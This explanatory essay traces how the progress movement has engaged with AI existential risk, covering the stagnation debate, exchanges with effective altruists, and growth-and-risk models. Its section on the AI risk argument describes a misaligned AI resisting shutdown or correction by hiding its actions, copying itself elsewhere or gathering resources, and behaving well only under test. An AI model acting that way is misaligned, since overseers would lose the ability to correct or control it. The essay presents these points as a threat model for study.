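# How the progress movement has received AI safety and existential risk

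## The progress movement and the argument that AI is dangerous

The progress movement is a loose network of writers, economists, company founders and policy groups who hold that science, technology and economic growth are the main source of human well-being, and that people can learn to speed them up. Its other name, progress studies, comes from a 2019 magazine essay. By then, a separate group had spent more than a decade on the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Their field is AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Much of the field's early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

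The progress movement and effective altruism (EA) have close ties. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, and Jason Crawford, the progress movement's chief organiser, argued over the two movements' differences by email in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* Collier traced both to one milieu, "California techies crossed with wonky economists". Crawford added that both overlap with the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. So the progress movement's members heard early the argument that AI is dangerous, often from people they knew.

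### The 2019 essay

In July 2019, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in *The Atlantic* (Collison and Cowen, 2019). They defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Scholars already studied parts of this, they wrote, but in separate disciplines that rarely share findings. Someone who wants to know how to find and train gifted students, for example, has to consult psychometrics, sociology, anthropology, education research and economics, whose practitioners do not necessarily attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals. Collison and Cowen wanted a common school of thought with a practical purpose, "closer to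 medicine than biology". Its success would depend on whether universities, funding agencies and policy makers acted on what it found.

Much of the essay concerns the institutions that produce discoveries. Collison and Cowen cited an estimate by Pierre Azoulay and co-authors that long grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made promising scientists 96 percent more likely to do breakthrough work. They also noted that in 1980 the National Institutes of Health, America's largest funder of science, gave scientists under 40 twelve times as much as it gave those over 50, but by 2019 the older group was getting five times as much as the younger. They drew no firm lesson from either figure, but complained that hardly anyone was checking what effects such funding choices had.

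The case for working on progress rests on compound growth. If living standards rise by 1 percent a year, children reach adulthood 35 percent better off than their parents. At 3 percent, they are about two and a half times as well off.

The essay does not mention AI. It lists problems including disease, climate change, poverty, natural disasters, slow travel and poor schooling, and its remedy for all of them is more progress. It does not discuss dangers that progress itself might create, unless one counts climate change.

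Coyle (2019), an economist at Cambridge, described "a flurry of righteous indignation" from academics who thought the proposed field of progress studies already existed. Cowen replied in *We need a new science of progress* (2019), on his blog Marginal Revolution, that the essay proposing the field discussed its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. The blogger Scott Alexander also remembered the first reaction as mostly negative, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* that five years later the field had grown enough to hold its own conference.

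The critics were right that the ideas had a long history, and the movement draws on it. It starts from what the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calls the "Great Fact", the enormous rise in material living standards over roughly two hundred years. Crawford took this as the movement's first premise in The Roots of Progress' *Progress, humanism, agency*. (Humanism here means judging progress by what it does for human lives, and agency means the belief that people can shape their future.) The movement took from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physician Hans Rosling the habit of charting falling poverty and longer lives and, as the Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress* relates, of crediting the gains to reason, science and, to some degree, markets. The physicist David Deutsch supplied a wider definition of progress, which Crawford, writing on The Roots of Progress, set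 beside Collison and Cowen's. It includes better political institutions and better moral values as well as better machines. On that definition, learning to handle a dangerous technology would itself be progress. A more recent source was an article by Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen, which argued that science was yielding less for each dollar than it used to. Collison calls the 2019 essay in some ways a sequel to that article.

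### The stagnation claim

That article points to the claim that technological and economic progress in rich countries has slowed since about 1970. This claim led many members to join the movement, though the 2019 essay does not make it. Cowen had argued in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from life in 1953. He drew on conversations with the investor Peter Thiel, who saw plenty of innovation in "the world of bits" and little in "the world of atoms", such as transport, energy and medicine. Jon Baskin, who interviewed Cowen for *The Point*, presented progress studies as Cowen's response to the slowdown.

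The numbers come mostly from the economist Robert Gordon. Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, reported that American output per hour of work grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970. Crawford, in *If progress has stalled, we need to know why*, gives Gordon's figure for 1970 to 2014 as 1.62 percent. Compounded over fifty years, the first rate multiplies output per hour by about four, and the second by a little more than two.

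Gordon then asked what caused the difference. Output per hour can rise because workers have more schooling or equipment, or because of a remainder called total factor productivity, which economists use as a stand-in for technology and better organisation. Schooling and equipment contributed about as much after 1970 as before, but growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 to about 0.5 percent afterwards, apart from a better decade between 1994 and 2004. Gordon argues that a cluster of great inventions in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, transformed nearly everything people did, whereas digital technology transformed entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

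Critics have two main replies. One is that the statistics miss free goods such as Wikipedia and online search. Crawford, who doubted the slowdown himself before he surveyed the evidence, answers that the estimated value of these goods is at least ten times too small to account for the missing growth, and that the statistics also missed plenty before 1970, including penicillin. The other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that growth can slow while technology advances as fast as ever. Clancy makes this case in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, using work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath. When people spend a rising share of their income on services, where output per hour climbs slowly, average productivity growth falls even if invention in every industry continues as before. This weakens the inference from productivity figures to a technological slowdown. It is less effective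 against evidence from particular technologies, such as nuclear power, which stalled at about a fifth of American electricity, and airliners, which fly slightly slower than they once did.

People who believe in the slowdown disagree about its cause and how long it will last. Thiel blames a culture that has grown afraid of risk. Cowen predicted around 2011 that the slump would end within twenty years. Gordon expected it to last, and forecast that output per hour would grow by only 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. He had already included artificial intelligence among the inventions behind that growth.

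So far the forecast looks too low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. A later bulletin, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, gives the same rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. This rate equals the average since 1947 but is below that of Gordon's golden half-century, though his series and the bureau's may not match exactly. There has been little recovery in Thiel's world of atoms, as output per hour in manufacturing has grown by only 0.5 percent a year since late 2019.

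People who believe the rich world lost fifty years of progress to timidity and bad rules see AI as the best chance in a long while to end the stagnation, and they fear that slowing it down would repeat the original mistake.

### Who belongs to the movement

Three organisations do much of the movement's work. The Roots of Progress Institute, which Crawford founded, trains writers, runs an annual conference and aims to build "a culture of progress". *Works in Progress*, a magazine that began in 2020 and now belongs to Stripe, covers economic growth, cities, medical research, energy and much else. *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022) launched the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, with the mission of accelerating progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". The think tank works on science funding, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging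 technology. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in EA.

Several groups that would not otherwise be allied gather around these bodies. In his exchange with Collier, Crawford listed libertarian-leaning advocates who treat economic growth as a moral imperative, and left-leaning "supply-side progressives", who want government to increase the supply of things people need. There are also right-leaning enthusiasts for "American dynamism". Other groups formed around a single problem. Pro-housing campaigners, or YIMBYs (for "yes in my back yard"), want cities to permit more homes. Metascience researchers study how to organise and fund research, and ecomodernists want to solve environmental problems with technology and growth. The progressives among these groups overlap with the abundance movement, a political current that wants government to make it easier to build housing,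 energy, infrastructure and technology. In its launch essay, the Institute for Progress named Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, two of the abundance movement's best-known writers, as allies.

According to Crawford, the progress movement's members share a belief that science, technology and growth are good and that the world should have more of them. That belief doesn't imply any view on whether AI could destroy humanity, so a metascience researcher and a growth libertarian can both belong to the movement and disagree completely on the question. A campaigner for more housing may never have considered it.

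Membership is informal, so the movement's boundaries are unclear. Collison, Cowen, Crawford and the staff of the three bodies are clearly members. Pinker and Deutsch are better described as sources, because they defended progress before the movement had a name and its members quote them constantly. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is close to the movement but has his own programme, d/acc, which would accelerate defensive and decentralised technologies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praises technology more loudly than almost anyone in the movement, and outsiders often take him for its spokesman, but he is closer to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. *Asterisk* published the exchange between Collier and Crawford under a line hoping that Andreessen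 would not read it "and polarize everyone again". The opinions of Pinker, Deutsch, Buterin and Andreessen are better evidence of the thinking around the movement than of what its members believe.

### The AI risk argument

These people are divided over existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, think such risks outweigh nearly everything else, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. The argument that AI is dangerous does not require longtermism. Collier is not a longtermist, and she worries about technologies that could appear within a few decades and would affect people now alive.

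The argument has circulated since at least the late 2000s. Collier recalls that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was then debating the economist Robin Hanson over whether superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The argument's many versions share four premises.

1. AI may far exceed human ability. Human intelligence is no natural ceiling, and companies are spending heavily to pass it. The end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Software of that kind could also run fast, in many copies, and help to design its own successors.

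2. Its goals may differ from ours. Developers do not write a modern AI system's aims line by line. They train it, rewarding some outputs over others, and they cannot yet reliably tell from the result what the system will pursue in circumstances the training never covered. A system that behaves well under test may do so for reasons that stop applying afterwards.

3. It may then be beyond correction. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve less of it once somebody switches it off or changes its aims. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have grounds to resist, whether by hiding what it is doing, by copying itself elsewhere or by gathering resources. No malice or emotion need come into it.

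4. The first failure may be final. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safe by studying explosions and crashes. If a failure of control leaves humanity dead or powerless, nobody is in a position to study it and try again.

The argument needs all four premises. People could fix an AI with odd goals if its abilities were modest, and they would benefit greatly from a very capable AI that wanted what they want. Even an uncontrollable AI might do damage that humanity survives and learns from, so the last premise is needed too. A person's p(doom) is the probability he or she puts on an existential catastrophe from AI. For this route, it is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Someone who gave every step an even chance would arrive at about 6 percent. People also use the term to mean different things. Collier complains of conversations in which one party means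 extinction and the other means a future where AI overlords keep humans on Earth as if in a nature preserve. The argument covers only loss of control. People could also do great harm by using an obedient AI to make weapons, and that danger requires neither premise 2 nor premise 3.

Some of the premises challenge the movement's beliefs more than others. Premise 1 is close to good news for people who have spent years worrying about stagnation. Crawford describes the movement's temper as Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in that it favors letting many people try things, having them compete, and keeping what works. Premise 4 is uncomfortable for the movement because this method assumes that the failures are survivable.

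Events have also moved fastest on Premise 1. Today's leading systems grew out of language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text. In The Roots of Progress' *As we may vibe* (2026), Crawford, a former software engineer, described how developers turned these models into agents, systems that carry out tasks. Developers let the models reason on a scratchpad before answering, gave them tools such as web search and the means to run code, and ran them in a loop of planning how to reach a goal, carrying out the plan, checking the result and planning again. By late 2025 some programmers left all their coding to such agents. Crawford himself built a to-do app and an arithmetic game for his daughter by describing them to Claude Code, an agent from the company Anthropic. In March 2026 he saw memory as the main weakness, since every session started blank. As of December, the strongest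 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Crawford could still correct his agents. When he noticed that Claude Code was not writing automated tests, a basic precaution in software, he had it follow written rules requiring them. Premise 3 is about a system with the ability and a reason to get around such rules.

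## Progress studies and effective altruism

People who agree on how likely AI is to destroy humanity can still disagree about how much progress to give up to reduce that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longtermist answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), before either effective altruism or the progress movement had a name.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom began by arguing that, with very advanced technology, the reachable universe could support a vast population living happy lives, and that every year of delay in reaching that point prevents some of those lives. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would therefore seem bound to advance technology as fast as possible.

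Bostrom then compared the harm from delay with the harm from extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years and is about equally good throughout, a delay of ten million years would reduce its value by 1 percent. Adding one percentage point to the risk that this future never happens would reduce its expected value by the same amount. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People could realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so a utilitarian should work on making it safe and worry little about when it arrives.

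This argument only works if people who don't yet exist count as much as people who do. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody in particular, and nobody suffers by never being born. Delay then looks much worse, because people alive today will die while they wait. Much later, Bostrom himself reasoned from that view and reached nearly opposite advice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and finds that for people now living, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He has not withdrawn the older argument, and he warned in a note to the paper that he had set aside the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk.

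His Oxford colleague Toby Ord later questioned whether faster progress has any value at all. Ord (2024) pointed out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that its benefit depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Cowen's case for growth

Tyler Cowen shares the longtermists' starting premise but argues for growth. Stripe's publishing arm released his book *Stubborn Attachments* in October 2018. A few weeks earlier, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, had questioned him about it in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

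Economists usually discount the future, treating a benefit as worth less the later it comes. Cowen accepts this for a company's cash flow but not for human well-being. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today would outweigh nearly 40 billion lives five hundred years from now. He also considers astronauts who travel close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged only a little. It would be absurd to care less about their welfare because of how fast they traveled. Cowen had written a paper against discounting with the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was one of the influences on the book.

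If the distant future counts in full, anything that compounds becomes extremely valuable. Cowen borrows the economist Frank Knight's idea of the Crusonia plant, an imaginary plant that grows forever. He thinks a well-run modern economy is a real example, because most new ideas survive and people build on them. If our ancestors a thousand years ago had accepted growth one percentage point lower, he says, we would all be extremely poor today and live to about 40.

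Cowen also uses growth to get around an old difficulty in economics. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed method of adding up the results. Cowen argues that over several generations the differences become too large for this to matter much. He says a society with three to five times the living standard of another is better, and that people confirm this by where they choose to migrate. Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* explains that he means wealth in a broad sense, including a clean environment, leisure and human rights. The Cato Institute's review, *Stubborn Attachments*, objects that people won't agree on what belongs in this broader measure, so the old difficulty returns. That is a real problem for choosing between two policies today, but a much smaller one for the kind of comparison Cowen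 relies on, such as between the present and the eighteenth century.

Cowen's rule is to maximise the rate of sustainable growth without violating human rights. Wiblin pressed him on the word "sustainable", asking why anyone should work on raising the rate when they could work on making sure it never drops to zero. Cowen replied that growth and stability usually go together, because a society that stays poor risks being conquered. He thought that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would collapse or lose their freedom. Wiblin accepted that stagnation would be dangerous but doubted that raising growth from 4 percent to 8 percent would make anyone safer. Cowen answered that the United States was growing at 2.7 percent in a boom, nowhere near a dangerous rate.

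Earlier drafts of the book contained much more about existential risk. Cowen cut that material over several years, after the judge Richard Posner and then others published books on the subject. He told Wiblin that he endorsed most of what EAs had written about it, but thought people underestimated growth.

Cowen differs from the longtermists mainly in his guess about how long civilisation will last. He expected a population of something like 10 billion to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. In a talk at Stanford he put the remaining span at six or seven centuries, and he later described an estimate of that sort as half joking and half serious. His reason is that small risks add up. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war were one in a thousand each year, the chance of one within a thousand years would be about 63 percent. A longtermist would reply that people should therefore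 try to lower the yearly chance, and Cowen's position holds up only if they mostly can't.

He sometimes reasons as longtermists do. In response to the objection that history may be about to go into reverse, he told Wiblin that even if decline had a 37 percent chance, progress would still dominate the calculation because so much more is at stake if it continues. Bostrom also multiplies probabilities by enormous stakes.

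### The 2021 exchange

In December 2020 Jason Crawford answered questions on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, in *AMA* ("ask me anything"; Crawford, 2020). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked him why a longtermist should work on economic growth. Todd wrote that the world spent more than $1 trillion a year on research and development, while AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics each received well under $100 million. He argued that an extra dollar does the most good on important problems that few people are working on, so work on the long-term future could be several orders of magnitude more effective. He had never seen a supporter of progress studies answer this clearly. Crawford drafted an essay in reply but dropped it after feedback gave him second thoughts.

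In June 2021 Crawford returned with his own questions. Max Daniel, who worked with Ord at Oxford, had just listed what he saw as the differences between the two movements. Daniel wrote that both regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain for human well-being, but that EAs asked to name the most consequential events in history would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb. He said progress people worry that growth is running out, while EAs tend to expect it to speed up, above all because of AI, and worry that people will mismanage it. Crawford thought this was a fair description.

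His own post, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (XR stands for existential risk), compares humanity to passengers in a car on the highway of progress. Both movements want the trip to continue, and to go faster if the car won't crash. EAs think the car is out of control and want better steering before anyone accelerates. Progress people think it is already slowing down and treat steering as secondary. Other passengers are yelling to slow down or turn around, a few are sabotaging the car, and it might leave the road before the two movements settle their argument.

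Crawford asked effective altruists whether there is any sacrifice they would refuse to make to reduce existential risk, and whether they presume new technology is good or bad until shown otherwise. He also asked what the moral and social progress they want would consist of, and what they make of the many people who oppose progress.

The last two got replies with little substance. One EA admitted to not thinking much about the opponents of progress, and a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) had no clear idea of what moral progress would involve. The answers on technology were friendlier than Crawford had expected. Nobody wanted to halt progress in general, and several people thought it good on balance and worried only about AI and parts of biology. Their main point, which Todd had also made, was that progress already has plenty of backers.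 One commenter cited Ord's suggestion that the world spend 0.1 percent of its income, roughly what it spends on ice cream, on reducing existential risk, and estimated that this would be about a thousand times what was being spent at the time.

Another EA commenter revised the metaphor. People in the progress movement seemed to picture a holiday drive, where time is short and going faster lets you see more. The commenter instead pictured a family leaving a bad place for a good one, for whom getting there matters far more than getting there early.

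The question of how much delay a reduction in risk would justify caused the most trouble. Crawford suspected that EAs were falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an unimaginably large reward for your wallet, and you hand it over because even a tiny chance of the reward outweighs the loss. On Bostrom's figures, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Crawford reasoned that a thousandth of a point must then be worth 10,000 years, and asked whether anyone would accept that. The blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies said yes in the abstract, but added that in practice nobody could recognise so small a reduction. Another commenter rejected an even more extreme trade and noted that Bostrom doesn't give total utilitarianism all the weight either.

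Most EAs answered that the probabilities weren't small. Ord had estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about one in six. Crawford replied that this missed the point, because he was concerned with the difference a given choice would make. Even if Ord is right, he asked, which choices would lower that chance, and what would they sacrifice compared with the course the progress movement recommends? He also asked how sure anyone is of those estimates, or even of whether the effect is good or bad.

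These are the right questions to ask of any proposal, because a large danger doesn't guarantee that a particular project will do much about it. They are awkward for the progress movement too. One commenter pointed out that a single donation to a campaign for more science funding will almost certainly not decide the vote, though the campaign as a whole might. The alignment researcher guessed that AI safety workers together could reduce existential risk by about 3 percentage points. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that would justify a delay of 30 million years, but the estimate was offhand, and Crawford had asked for something firmer.

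He thought progress work had better prospects because it seemed much more obvious to him that people could add a percentage point or two to annual growth than that they could prevent an AI catastrophe. Growth has a history and data, he reasoned, and governments can try another policy if one fails. A commenter replied that neither side can experiment on what it really cares about, since no one can build a superintelligence to see whether it is safe or run a trial on the world economy. But alignment researchers can at least train a present-day system, apply a proposed safety method and see the result within hours or weeks. The commenter was willing to believe that progress work was ten times more likely to succeed, but not a thousand times.

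Crawford was probably too confident about growth. An extra 1.2 points a year would reverse the entire slowdown that Robert Gordon measured in American productivity, which half a century of economic policy had failed to do.

Daniel showed that the value of faster growth depends heavily on the time horizon. Over five hundred years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles about 21 times and one growing at 2 percent about 14 times, so the faster one ends up roughly a hundred times richer. If civilisation then ended, little else could have mattered as much. But growth at familiar rates can't continue for long on a cosmic scale. Daniel quoted Robin Hanson's calculation that ten thousand years of such growth would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰, while the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. So if civilisation lasts for billions of years, a higher growth rate today only makes the economy reach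 its plateau slightly sooner.

Crawford found this better than the usual complaint that the Earth is finite, but he didn't trust anybody to reason across so many orders of magnitude. He suggested that value might lie in arrangements of matter, which would leave far more room to grow, and asked whether people should discount the distant future at least for their ignorance of it. Daniel agreed that his physics might be wrong, but said that he would then have no idea what to do instead, and saw no reason to conclude that he should work on growth. By the end he suspected that the real disagreement was about whether enough people could do enough to reduce the risk of extinction, rather than about the limits of growth. That question has held up better than most of the thread because it is about what works, and people can investigate it without first settling how much the distant future matters.

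### Altruism, spreadsheets and fragile progress

Three years later Collier and Crawford went over much of this ground in *Asterisk*, where their disagreements are easier to separate. Some concern values. Crawford said he was neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He holds what he calls a kind of enlightened egoism, in which each person has their own good, but human biology gives everyone some shared values, such as life, health and happiness, and people do well by cooperating and trading. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would spoil a coat to save a child drowning nearby should make similar sacrifices for the distant poor. Crawford agrees that you'd be "kind of a monster" to let the child drown, but he denies that anything follows about the distant poor. He wants to live in a world of progress, and wants the same for everyone he cares about, now or in the future.

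Collier replied that she was an altruist and close enough to a utilitarian, but she didn't rely on Singer because he skips what she considers the hard part, working out how to help people far away. Earlier she had pointed out that Crawford's public case for progress sounds a lot like EA. He says progress should be a priority because it has done more for human well-being than anything else in history, which is how an EA would argue for a cause.

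An egoist has plenty of reason to fear AI, which could kill him along with everyone else, but much less reason to accept a long delay for the sake of people born in a thousand years. Crawford more or less acknowledged this in 2021, when he wondered whether he would favour speed less if medicine had already cured ageing.

Crawford complained that EAs trust their models even when the results defy common sense. He joked that they fund a project because a spreadsheet values it at "10,483.5 QALYs" (a QALY is a year of life in full health). Progress funders instead look for brilliant people with crazy ideas. Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures, works this way. He told Wiblin that he judges the person before the project and makes the final decision himself. Crawford also finds EA technocratic, too ready to assume that educated experts should run things, which fits poorly with the progress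 movement's Hayekian leanings.

Collier conceded that spreadsheets leave things out and can be badly wrong about unlikely risks, and said that among EAs she is usually the one arguing against the model. But building one forces her to check her instincts, which are "sometimes extremely wrong", and she finds the exercise useful even when she throws away the answer. She also attributed some of the difference to funding. Progress funders think like venture capitalists, while EA donors believe that the best charities for the poor save a life for about every $3,000, so a million-dollar bet on a gifted eccentric has to be worth more than 300 lives. EA donors still make such bets often, she said, but feel obliged to justify them. She conceded less on AI, where Crawford said the progress community tends to refuse to state probabilities at all.

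The two movements also disagree about how easily progress can be stopped. Crawford thinks EAs regard progress as almost unstoppable, so that an all-out effort against it might delay it by a decade or two. He and his allies think progress is fragile. Most inventive periods in history soon died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. If progress always resumes, a pause delays it only for as long as the pause lasts, but if progress is fragile, it might never start again.

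Collier answered that Crawford seemed to be imagining a single lever, with more progress at one end and less at the other. Collier argued that a society that can steer progress might choose vaccines for neglected tropical diseases over tools for making bioweapons. Crawford agreed that steering is possible, but complained that EAs praise it in general and seldom work out what to do in a given field, and that the idea then turns into calls for a pause.

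Much of his worry is about public opinion, which he rarely hears EAs discuss. He said that when they do, they talk about "coordination", a word he thought didn't fit conflicts like the one between the driverless-car company Waymo and the San Francisco mob that burned one of its cars. Collier admitted that warnings can go too far. Reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout had contributed to the overregulation of American nuclear power, which she called a terrible mistake, and she could easily imagine EAs making a similar one. But she doubted that fast progress requires an optimistic public. Electrification, cars, plastics and radio date mostly from the 1880s to the 1930s, when people were deeply anxious about what technology was doing to their lives. In her view, the optimism of the 1950s came from stability. If she is right, public fear is partly caused by rapid change and is weak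 evidence that progress is about to stop.

### Collison and Cowen on EA

The two founders of progress studies have been kinder to EA than talk of rivalry would suggest. In a June 2020 interview with Crawford, *Patrick Collison on R&D funding, Effective Altruism, fallibilism, and more*, Collison said he was delighted by EA's growth but didn't think everyone should join. He compared it to a new metal detector that is very good at finding certain metals other detectors miss. He thought following EA would probably not have led David Hume to write *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which proved valuable. Some EAs replied that he had charity rankings in mind and was overlooking how much philosophy and other unmeasurable work the movement supports.

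Collison praised Ord's book on existential risk and said people should take the subject seriously, but he was four or five times as concerned about too little progress as about too much. He suspected that society could deal with most of the risks without redirecting much of its effort, and that generating enough progress would be harder.

Cowen has known the movement for longer and has more disagreements with it. In *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he defended rich alumni's donations to Harvard, which EAs consider a poor use of money, by calling the university a "self-replicating cluster of creativity". By December 2022, when he spoke about EA at the University of St Andrews, he rated it strongly positive overall. He said it attracted more talented young people than anything else he knew of, and that conventional charity was so bad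 that any serious attempt to improve on it was welcome.

His objections were partly philosophical. EAs hold that everyone's interests count equally. Cowen agreed that people and governments are far too partial, but he didn't think impartiality could be complete. He argued that if aliens invaded, nearly everyone would fight for the humans without first working out whether the aliens would get more happiness from the Earth. He also thought EAs had focused on the wrong catastrophe. He worried more about war, especially nuclear war, than about AI, and was at least fifty times more worried about war than some of the EAs he knew. But he didn't think EA had anything special to contribute on Ukraine or Taiwan, so he saw less reason to put existential risk at the centre of the movement. Finally, he predicted that EA would drift towards the outlook of its young, educated, coastal American members and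 end up as a branch of Democratic Party thinking about philanthropy.

Both men judge EA at the margin. They think the world would gain from somewhat more of it but would not want it to guide everybody. Many of the EAs who answered Crawford in 2021 said much the same about progress studies. They were glad it existed but would have put additional money elsewhere.

### Are the two movements counterparts?

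Progress studies and EA have influenced each other. Donors linked to EA paid for some of Crawford's early work, and he founded a Progress Forum, which Hear This Idea's *Jason Crawford on Progress Studies* described as similar to the EA Forum. Wiblin told Cowen that perhaps no other writer had influenced him more, and that Cowen's blog had prompted him to study economics. Cowen noticed EA's ideas in many of the smartest applicants to Emergent Ventures, according to Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*.

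The two movements can want the same invention for different reasons. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that could kill germs in the air of occupied rooms. Collier's EA friends wanted it as a defence against future pandemics, especially engineered ones. She suggested to them that people in the progress movement might pay for a study because ordinary colds and flu reduce productivity so much. About two days later, Crawford made the same point in a tweet.

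The two movements' origins are less alike. Crawford describes EA's history as a chain of deductions, from Singer's duty to the poor, to calculating lives saved per dollar, to the quadrillions of people who might live in future, and so to extinction. Collier says it didn't happen in that order. Between about 2007 and 2009, William MacAskill and Ord were persuading people in Oxford to give to the global poor, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were deciding that their charity evaluator, GiveWell, should do the same, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing about superintelligence. These groups joined forces later and still haven't fully merged. On either account, effective altruists were asking how to do the most good, whereas the progress movement began with its founders' belief that the progress of the past few centuries was the best thing ever to happen to humanity and that people should keep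 it going.

So "counterpart" describes the people and institutions better than it describes the ideas. EA is a way of choosing among causes, and progress is one of the causes its members can choose. Open Philanthropy, then the largest EA funder, was already making grants in innovation policy and metascience when Collier and Crawford wrote. An EA who came to believe that growth did the most good would have to work on it. The progress movement's founding belief doesn't require its members to compare progress with anything else, which helps explain why Todd waited so long for an answer.

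## Whether growth makes catastrophe more or less likely

Wiblin and Cowen drew on history and intuition when they argued about growth and survival in their 2018 interview. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, put growth and existential risk into one economic model. Cowen posted the abstract of the first draft on his blog, Marginal Revolution (*Existential risk and growth*, 2019). In the fuller version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth would raise the risk of catastrophe at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He later worked at OpenAI and has since rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

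### Time spent in danger

These models start from the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 0.2 percent for a century, after which some new technology ends the danger. The chance of getting through all hundred years is 0.998 to the hundredth power, or about 82 percent, so the total risk is about 18 percent. If people invent the same things in the same order but twice as fast, they spend only fifty years in danger and the total risk falls to about 9.5 percent. If they stop inventing, the danger never ends, so the total risk reaches 86 percent within a thousand years and keeps rising towards 100 percent.

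Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, proved a general version of this. They let the hazard rate depend on the level of technology and added it up over the whole future. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the sum to stay finite. In that case, moving faster along the same path lowers the sum. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying can't make it more likely. They imagined resetting the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

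The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compared humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay put and will be safe only at the top. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels with no good alternative. If it stopped after engineered pathogens became cheap to make but before anyone had a defence against them, people would live with that danger for as long as the standstill lasted.

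This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it has much less force against a pause. At 0.2 percent a year, a five-year wait adds about one percentage point of risk, even if AI would remove all the other dangers once it arrived. A five-year halt to frontier AI would therefore improve the odds of survival if it cut the risk from AI by more than that. Such a halt would not be stagnation, since work on vaccines and reactors could continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem covers only a speed-up of all technologies together, and they accept that favouring protective ones may work better.

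### Why the hazard might fall

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall, and technology has arguably raised it over the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for an explanation in how wealth changes people's priorities. A rich person gains little from another dollar and has more to lose by dying, so as a society gets richer, it should give up a larger share of its possible consumption to stay alive.

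In their model the hazard rate is k × Aᵅ × xᵝ, where k is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest is given up for safety, whether by monitoring for pandemics or by forgoing profitable but risky processes. The exponent α sets how strongly new technology raises the hazard rate, and β sets how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Each year a planner, who may care little about the distant future, picks x to maximize people's well-being over time.

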